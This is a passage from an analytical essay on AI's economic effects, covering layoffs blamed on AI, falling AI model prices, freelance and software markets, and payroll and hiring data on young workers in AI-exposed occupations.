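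The baseline for comparison was a plan, which may have been generous, and the engineer helped to collect the data. The engineer's measured output per hour rose fivefold, partly because the mix of work changed. Each piece of work still took between 15 and 20 days, perhaps because other staff had to check accessibility and approve each feature. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the limits were the quality of the specifications and the engineer's knowledge of the bank. The engineer had worked with the bank's systems for four years, and another programmer with the same agents might have done much worse, so the labour the bank still needed was far from a commodity.

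Technical workers elsewhere also believe AI helps more each year. In METR's survey from May, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR looked at some respondents' public output and suspected the highest estimates were too high. The trend could still be informative if people exaggerate to about the same degree each time. But respondents gave the 2025 estimate from memory a year later, when better tools may have made the old ones seem worse.

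### Layoffs blamed on AI

In February 2026 Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, announced that it would cut 4,000 jobs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller and flatter teams, and cited improvements in models in late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with reporting by Bloomberg and the Guardian that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and that employees disputed Dorsey's view of what AI could do there. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that she had seen very limited productivity gains. Block offered her a 75 percent raise to stay, but she left.

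Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65 percent of new code. But an activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. The cuts also included 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented reality division, whereas one would expect AI to affect programming jobs throughout the company. Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press attributed the cuts to AI, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many managers and coordinators.

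Narayanan and Kapoor regard such stories as "AI washing", in which companies attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI because it looks better. That seems right for Snap and for the press coverage of Intuit. Block is less clear, because a company can be short of money and also believe that AI lets it manage with fewer people. Financial trouble may determine when a firm cuts jobs, while AI influences how many jobs it thinks it can cut. Block's employees were not neutral observers either, because they had just watched thousands of colleagues lose their jobs.

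Companies give a different account on official forms. In March 2025 New York became the first American state to ask employers giving notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box, according to the law firm Hunton. By late May 2026 one company, the coffee company Nespresso, had done so, the state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2 percent.

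This is good evidence against a wave of openly acknowledged AI layoffs in New York, but weaker evidence about AI's effect on employment. Employers have no obvious reason to tick the box, and doing so may bring them bad publicity. The form also covers only mass layoffs, so it misses firms that hire fewer people, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the main way AI reduces employment.

Executives have less to lose when answering a survey. In January 2026, Harvard Business Review published a survey of over 1,000 executives worldwide. In it, 21 percent said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent said they had made large cuts because of AI they were actually using. Narayanan and Kapoor take the difference as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. But the workers lost their jobs either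 way, so overestimating AI can reduce demand for labour before the technology does. If AI then disappoints, those firms will have to rehire or accept doing less. Because the survey reports the share of executives who made cuts, it gives no estimate of how many workers were affected.

### Who benefits from which answer

Managers have a reason to mention AI to investors, because it makes job cuts look like planning for the future instead of a correction of past mistakes. They don't have that reason when they fill in a government form. In a survey by the website Resume Templates, 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing money problems.

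Anthropic also wrote its prospectus for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as AI that improves AI, so a high share of code written by Claude is part of the sales pitch. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has probably counted its code honestly. But it could choose what to count, and lines of code give a far more impressive number than finished products would.

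Workers may play down what AI can do if they fear being replaced, or exaggerate it if their boss rewards AI use. Anonymous surveys reduce both temptations, but workers can still honestly misjudge their own speed.

Reports that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Anthropic sells AI that writes code, yet it reported in June that human code review had become a new bottleneck. It has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

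Workers can also report whether they would have done a task without AI, which commit records don't show. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff said that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a recurring error. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend that long on it, so the fixes did not replace four years of paid work.

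## Prices: AI work, freelance work and software products

If AI is turning office work into a commodity, buyers should be paying less for work that AI can do, and the price should keep falling as AI gets cheaper. A given level of AI ability has become much cheaper. Prices for human work and for software products seem to have changed far less, though the records are incomplete.

### What AI companies charge

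AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word, with separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks AI prices. The small models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost an eightieth as much.

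Small models have had the steepest cuts. OpenAI charged $6 per million tokens written for an earlier version of Luna in June 2026 (Willison 2026), then cut the price to $1.20 in July. By November it was charging $0.50 for the next version. OpenAI said in July that its AI had rewritten some of the software that runs its models and helped to reduce running costs by 20 percent (quoted in Willison 2026). That accounts for little of an 80 percent price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings or accepted a lower profit margin. Prices can also rise. Google introduced two Gemini 4 models at $10 per million tokens written and scheduled the price to double on 1 December.

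List prices say little about the price of a fixed level of ability, because each new model can do more than the last. To measure that, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest price on offer. They then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell, and got a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same range. Other estimates vary widely, including an older series from Epoch AI, a coding benchmark cited in *The Customer Is the Builder*, and the token prices that Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, collected:

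| What the estimate follows | Period | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| A given score in science, mathematics or programming (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times a year |
| A score of about 27% on hard mathematics problems (Epoch AI) | April to December 2025 | About 3 times in eight months |
| At least 60% on the Aider coding benchmark (*The Customer Is the Builder*) | December 2024 to August 2025 | 39 times in eight months |
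| GPT-4's score on advanced science questions (Epoch AI's older series) | Three years to about early 2025 | 40 times a year |
| A token from a cheap model (Du) | 2020 to 2026 | Half every 1.1 years |

Du's figure is the slowest because it tracks the price of cheap models as a group, and those models improved greatly over the period. Epoch AI now regards its older series as weak evidence because it did not count the extra tokens that newer models use to reason before they answer, and it was probably vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests. Even a factor of five to ten may be too high for ordinary work, because developers often train cheap models to imitate expensive ones, and the imitations tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

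### Larger bills

A given level of AI ability is getting cheaper, but the most capable models are getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. Models with the same token price can also differ widely in what they cost to run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, but one set of benchmarks cost $5,324 to run with Astra and $13,129 with Fable.

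Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 percent less per token than GPT-6 Astra, but at maximum effort its pelican cost 89 cents and the older model's cost 63 cents. The newer model was cheaper at the next two settings down. One drawing per setting is weak evidence, but the results illustrate why a buyer can't work out the cost of a job from the price per token alone.

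Companies that use AI heavily now spend sums per worker comparable to a salary. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reported in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so its actual costs are lower, and few other firms spend nearly as much per worker. The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April.

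The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes an extreme case in which the developer of an open-source AI project ran 100 coding agents for a month, at about $13,000 each. Even if the agents ran nonstop, that is $18 an hour each, several times Zhu's theoretical ceiling of roughly $2 to $3.50 an hour for a leading model that works as fast as a person. The Next Web estimates that more economical use could have cut the bill to $300,000, or about $4 an hour per agent.

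These companies now spend more on AI even though the price of a given ability has fallen, so the amount of AI work they buy must have grown faster than its price dropped. They buy more partly because AI is cheaper and partly because newer models can do jobs that older ones could not.

### Models that anyone can run

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their trained models, so any firm with suitable chips can run these "open-weight" models and sell access. Competition between these firms should keep the price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues use this link between price and cost to separate the causes of falling prices. They attribute a roughly threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and smaller falls to better chips and to competition. Prices of closed models fell slightly faster than those of open-weight models, which suggests that the closed models'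 owners had larger profit margins to cut.

In November 2025, open-weight models were mostly the cheapest way to get a low or middling score, while closed models had the highest scores. The gap in scores has since narrowed. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10 per million tokens written and promised to publish the model by 4 November. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53 and cost five times as much per token. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost twice as much as Kimi.

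Within four weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a new top model priced 20 percent below its predecessor. Moonshot's Kimi may have influenced their pricing, but the two companies were also competing with each other, and both still charge four times what Moonshot does. A gap that large would not last if buyers thought the models were interchangeable. Some buyers have good reason to think they aren't. In cyber-security, for example, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models.

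An older level of ability is enough for a lot of everyday work. The investor Tunguz calculates that 84 percent of the tokens bought through OpenRouter, a site that sells access to many models, come from models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these cost 2.5 percent as much as Claude Fable 5 and deliver about 77 percent of the leading models' performance. OpenRouter's customers are probably keener than most to compare prices, but the pattern fits Genewein and colleagues' expectation that older abilities would sell at commodity prices while the newest stayed expensive.

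### From a cheap run to a cheap result

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished calculations from current physics research. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of them right at an average cost of under $3, whereas a day of an expert's time would cost hundreds of dollars. The comparison is unusually favourable to the agent because Chandra and colleagues already had the answers, so marking cost nearly nothing. They also point out that a physicist has to choose a good question and turn it into a definite calculation before handing it to an agent.

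Broader tasks cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which covers physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $27 a run on average, and one run in twenty cost more than $91. A low success rate raises the cost of each success further. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. The model resolved two, and the other 66 attempts reached the limit. Those failed attempts alone cost $19,800, or $9,900 per conjecture resolved.

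For ordinary work, the employer also has to pay somebody to check each attempt. Assuming, as before, that the employer repeats failed attempts, the formula (*a* + *v*) / *p* becomes

cost per accepted result = (machine cost + checking hours × wage) / success rate

Suppose an agent's run costs $10, checking it takes half an hour at $100 an hour, and 60 percent of runs succeed. An accepted result costs ($10 + $50) / 0.6, or $100. A person paid the same wage who needed eight hours would cost $800. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

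| Who does the job | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| Person, eight hours | $800 |
| Agent, half an hour of checking | $100 |
| The same agent with free computing | $83 |
| The same agent with 90% success | $67 |
| The same agent with four hours of checking | $683 |

The agent costs less than the person as long as checking its work takes less than 4.7 hours. Free computing would save only another $17.

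The formula understates the cost of using the agent if it keeps failing at the same jobs, as METR found GPT-5 often did. If the employer tries the agent once on each job and pays a person $800 for each of the 40 percent it fails, the average cost is $60 + 0.4 × $800, or $380. But people make mistakes too, and the $800 doesn't include the cost of checking their work.

The saving is smaller when human work is cheap. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost the client $200, and Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41 percent of projects. If running and checking each attempt cost the same $60, a client who tried the agent first and hired a freelancer when it failed would pay an average of $178, a saving of 11 percent. Many clients might not think that worth the trouble.

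### Freelance platforms

Sites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are the nearest thing to an open market for office work. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), most jobs on Freelancer.com have a fixed budget. Freelancers submit bids, which the site ranks partly by the bidder's reviews. Buyers can therefore compare many freelancers in minutes, but freelancers aren't interchangeable, because a good record helps them win work.

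The first studies compared freelancers whose work ChatGPT could do against those in other trades, before and after its release in November 2022. One, summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found that freelancers in exposed trades such as writing got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less, which implies roughly 3 percent less per job. Translators also completed fewer jobs and earned less. After image generators appeared, the number of graphic design and 3D modelling jobs fell by more than a tenth.

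Other early studies found larger drops in orders. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Demirci and colleagues in which posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to jobs that needed more manual skill. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest falls in short jobs, which are presumably the easiest to specify. In fields such as machine-learning programming, where AI complements the worker, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Yiu and colleagues found that freelancers responded by bidding on fewer and different jobs. These findings are now dated, since most of them concern chatbots and early image generators rather than agents that can finish a job.

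*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, is the newest large source. It compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients post on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted a simple pattern of substitution: their share of posts fell if people used ChatGPT for them relatively often, and rose if people did so relatively little. Within programming, web development's share of posts fell by 2 percentage points over the year to early 2026, while mobile development's rose by 2.3.

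Posts that involve AI skills or tools offer fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month, and their hourly rates are higher too. Bigger projects may explain part of the difference in budgets, since these posts combine slightly more tasks on average. These are advertised amounts, and freelancers may accept less. Upwork also has an interest in showing that clients still need freelancers.

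Freelancers at the cheap end of the market describe falling prices. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of freelancers in Bangladesh, a former graphic designer recalled an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, and said that prices fell as the work became easier. Another freelancer described clients who justify lower offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." A client can say this without ever trying the AI. Willison's pelicans, also simple drawings, cost between 2 and 89 cents each, so even a $5 logo costs more than five times as much as the computing for such a drawing. The evidence is only a handful of recollections, though, and cheap competition from other freelancers could also have lowered prices.

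Average prices on a platform could easily hide such a fall. Suppose clients buy ten logos at $20 and two websites at $500, an average of $100 a job. If AI takes over the logos and the price of a website falls to $400, the average rises to $400 although no price has gone up. Something like this may be happening at Fiverr. *The Customer Is the Builder* notes that in Fiverr's latest reported quarter, active buyers were down 21.9 percent from a year earlier and marketplace revenue was down 15.5 percent, but spending per buyer rose. Fiverr's management partly blamed AI, particularly for the decline in simple work. At Upwork, which has more large projects, the number of clients fell 4.1 percent and the value of work sold fell 3.6 percent. A price index for freelance work would have to follow the same well-defined job from year to year, and none of these studies does that.

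### Building software instead of buying it

Long before AI, an extra copy of a software product cost almost nothing to make. Vendors could still charge for copies because writing a substitute would have cost each customer far more than buying one. Agents might remove that protection. A customer who only wants to crop pictures and remove backgrounds, for example, doesn't need to reproduce an entire image editor.

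*The Customer Is the Builder* compares the costs of buying and building software. Buying involves the subscription, the work of connecting and administering the product, and the disadvantages of being locked in. Building involves the initial programming and checking, the move from the old product, hosting, maintenance, and the expected cost of failures. In an invented example, a team of 20 that pays $15 per person a month spends $10,800 over three years. An engineer paid $100 an hour could build a substitute in ten hours with $200 of AI, for $1,200. If the tool then needs three hours of maintenance a month, the three-year total is $12,000 and buying is cheaper. If it needs two hours a month, the total is $8,400 and building is cheaper. AI accounts for less than 3% of the total in both cases.

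In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32 percent of 1,719 respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could use coding agents to build what they needed. The skipped purchase could be one small tool at a large company, and McKinsey did not ask how much money was involved. In a Stack Overflow survey, most of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house made small scripts or tools for their own team, and only 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid vendor.

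Spending has not shifted in the same direction. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The official statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so a team that built twice as much for the same pay would not raise the figure. The statistics also end before the strongest AI agents appeared.

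Individual products show a similar pattern. On Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs, the free program Bruno now gets 54 percent as many yearly installs as Postman, a commercial product for testing connections between programs. But Postman's installs have more than doubled since 2019, and Bruno existed before ChatGPT. AppFlowy, a free alternative to the note-taking product Notion, has only 2.4 percent as many installs.

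Writing code is no longer the main obstacle to producing software. In autumn 2026 a project called the Craft suite used agents to produce free versions of 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop and Excel, and accumulated 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. But according to the project's own plans, the median program is 50 percent ready for real work. A business that needs accurate accounts would still have to pay somebody to finish, test and maintain such a program.

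None of this measures subscription prices. *The Customer Is the Builder* found no evidence yet on how far support, data and trust protect vendors' prices or renewals. A vendor could lose pricing power without losing customers if buyers negotiated discounts by threatening to build their own tools, much as the Bangladeshi freelancers' clients did. Vendors rarely publish what large customers pay, and such discounts might not show up in total spending if firms bought more software at lower prices.

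### Which prices have followed the cost of computing

Of the prices in this section, those of small and open-weight AI models have moved most clearly towards the cost of computing. Several companies sell similar products, and when one cuts its prices, another soon follows. Prices for the strongest models remain some way above that cost, because buyers will pay several times as much for a better model.

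Prices for simple design work and some writing jobs have probably fallen too, though the evidence doesn't show how far. The data show no detectable fall for larger freelance projects. The value of work sold on Upwork fell by only 3.6 percent. If prices there were falling as fast as the price of AI, by a large factor every year, clients would have to be ordering several times as much work as a year earlier. There is also no sign that software subscription prices have followed computing costs, though there is so little data on what customers pay that a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed.

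Prices for human work might never fall that low, even where machines take over completely. A designer who can't live on what clients offer for logos will stop making them, so the platform will record fewer sales of human-made logos rather than lower prices. That may be why the early studies found much larger falls in orders than in earnings per job. In trades where this happens, the effect of AI will appear in employment before it appears in pay.

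## Payroll, hiring and enrolment data

If a machine can do junior office work for less than a graduate will accept, employers may stop hiring graduates long before anyone's salary falls. American payroll records fit this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen well behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of their older colleagues has not. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and some other researchers find little or no effect.

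### Measuring exposure

The study's main measure of AI exposure comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. An American government database lists the tasks in each occupation. For each task, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, one half if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks gets 0.6 if four tasks score 1, four score one half and two score 0.

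Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by this score and divide them into fifths. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed fifth, while home health aides are near the bottom of the ranking. A high score means only that AI could save time. A firm might then employ fewer people, or sell more with the same number.

They therefore also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. These data distinguish automation, where the user hands over a task, from complementary use, where the user and Claude work on it together.

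### What "19 percent below" means

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations had employed about 57 percent of this age group. For every 1,000 young workers at the start, the numbers changed roughly as follows:

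| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 430 | 473 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, they would have employed 627 young people. They actually employed 507, and this 19 percent shortfall is the study's headline figure. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

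About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so the figure is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have entered more exposed work. A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a programmer lowers employment in more exposed work and raises it in less exposed work. Total employment of young workers fell by only about 2 percent, though employment in every older age group grew, by up to 11 percent.

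Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

### Fewer hires at similar pay

The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Their departure rates have fallen since 2022, at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in others, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. The age group can shrink quickly without dismissals because roughly a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so a firm that stops replacing them soon has few left. Consistent with this, employers have officially attributed few layoffs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last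 another year.

Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages, but the difference is small compared with the gap in employment. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. The new-hire figures are the more useful test, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, which can hide a fall in pay. But ADP's base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a software developer's income.

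Developers are a slight exception. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen a lot, the next-youngest groups have shrunk modestly, and older groups have grown. Yet after ChatGPT's release, the youngest developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay, although their lead shrank towards the end of the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut the lowest-paid junior positions most, which would raise average pay among the remaining ones.

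In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo report the opposite pattern. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. But they pooled all ages, which would hide a fall in entry-level hiring. The decline was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners. Pay for the lowest-paid American workers had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so the end of that surge may explain part of the result.

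### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge (learned from textbooks and written procedures) more easily than tacit knowledge (gained through practice and mentoring). New graduates have mostly codified knowledge.

To test this, they scored each occupation on both. The codified score combines the formal education an occupation requires with subjects and activities such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit score combines required experience and on-the-job training with knowledge and activities such as mechanics, resolving conflicts and coaching. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

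When the knowledge a job requires is written down, a buyer can more easily specify a task and check the result, and a language model has probably trained on similar text. If this is right, the routine work of a junior lawyer or programmer could become a commodity, while their supervisor's judgement stays scarce. Catalini and colleagues make a similar prediction based on how easily firms can measure the work.

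The evidence that experience protects workers is stronger than the evidence that reliance on book learning puts them at risk. The codified score largely reflects how much education a job requires, and its link with slow growth is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of college graduates in the occupation. The link between tacit knowledge and growth for experienced workers holds after the same adjustment.

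The data on Claude use point the same way. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered automation, complementary use and total use together, only automation was significantly linked to falling employment of the youngest workers. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. The link was much weaker for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40, whose employment grew slightly faster where complementary use was higher. A general downturn in hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

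### Other causes

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates discourage projects that pay off years later, including much software. Remote work spread during the pandemic and may have made inexperienced staff harder to train. Technology firms had also hired too many people in 2021 and were cutting back.

Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. For the other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, adjusting for one factor at a time and then for three together:

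| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

The interest-rate test may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs, because its measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

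Education is the most serious challenge, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Graduates may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing what degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. These possibilities are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But a problem confined to graduates cannot explain why, even in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

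The gap is similar in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which is some evidence against a general hiring slowdown as the cause. Such a slowdown might hurt exposed young workers most because many of their jobs require a degree, so more of them enter the labour market at 22 or later and depend on new openings.

The timing also makes it hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, bringing exposed occupations roughly back to where they started by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and cannot be a return to normal. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024,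 and that earlier ones probably had other causes. If so, AI caused less than the whole 19 percent.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind by 13 points in the ADP sample but by 2 points in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and have more exposed jobs. Within professional, information and financial services, though, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health care and public administration. The gap therefore looks real in ordinary office industries, where commoditised work would presumably appear first, but the ADP sample is a poor guide to its size in the whole economy.

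### Government records in America and Denmark

In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) uses official records linking workers to employers to compare industries within each state by their exposure to AI. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth, after adjustment for other factors, while less exposed industries held steady. As in the ADP data, the fall came mainly from fewer hires. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

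Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain by AI taking over the work. Few firms could have reorganised around a new chatbot within months, and agents that finish whole programming tasks arrived only in 2025. Employers might have held back because they expected AI to improve, or something else may have happened at about the same time. Tucker also found some evidence that the trend had already changed around the start of the pandemic.

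Comparing junior hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that do not helps separate AI's effect from other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison because ADP's records are anonymous, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could make it for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including software development, accounting and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

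The study ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on users' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. It found no effect even among people who used a chatbot daily or said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, so employers rearranged work instead of cutting it.

In Denmark, too, young people's employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment, or about a quarter. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. It does not cover indirect effects, such as firms postponing hiring while they waited for better AI, or losing customers to competitors that used it. The comparison is also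 weakened because about 40 percent of workers at firms that did not encourage chatbot use had used a chatbot at work.

The Danish records end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots but hardly any agents. The American gap already averaged 13 points in 2024, so the Danish results bear on much of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed, but less on how the gap has widened since. Chen and Stratton, whose records from American companies run into 2026, also found no significant change in total employment after firms adopted agents.

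The Budget Lab at Yale University studies the whole workforce. It found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI changed very little in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on 14 October still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

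The Yale result is compatible with a large change among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford dashboard's sample in November 2022. If 57 percent of those jobs were in exposed occupations, an 11 percent fall in young workers' jobs in those occupations would remove less than 0.5 percent of all jobs in the sample. An analysis of the entire workforce could easily miss a fall that small, though the Yale result does limit how far the change can have spread.

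### Software job postings

Charts of collapsing demand for programmers usually use advertisements on the job site Indeed. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) shows that American software postings peaked on 28 February 2022, at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level. By the time ChatGPT came out, they had already dropped 39 percent from the peak, more than half of the eventual fall. A 2022 change in tax law also made American firms spread their deductions for developers' salaries over five years, until Congress reversed it in July 2025.

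Since May 2025, software job postings have risen by 28 percent while postings overall have been flat, though in July 2026 software postings were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Agents have become much better at programming over the same period, so if they were simply replacing programmers, demand should have weakened most then. The recovery fits better with cheaper software creating more work, or with better borrowing and tax conditions.

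Job advertisements are only a rough measure of hiring, because one may lead to several hires or to none. Employment in computer systems design and related services, which includes many jobs other than programming, has fallen by only 5 percent since its peak in March 2023. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40 percent in July to 29 percent in September, a swing large enough to suggest caution about short-term changes. Total postings are also a poor measure of demand for juniors, whose prospects could worsen while firms advertise for experienced staff.

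### Graduates without jobs, and students choosing other subjects

An Associated Press analysis found that about 7.1 percent of recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). Graduates in philosophy and art history now have higher employment rates.

Part of the explanation is that the number of recent computing graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, so many more of them would have had trouble finding work even if AI had never improved. Professors report that employers now want graduates who can skip the junior stage and supervise AI tools. More of the hiring now comes from small firms in other industries that want help with AI, including a civil engineering company that hired one student as its AI "evangelist". The ADP sample contains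 few very small firms, so it may miss some of these jobs.

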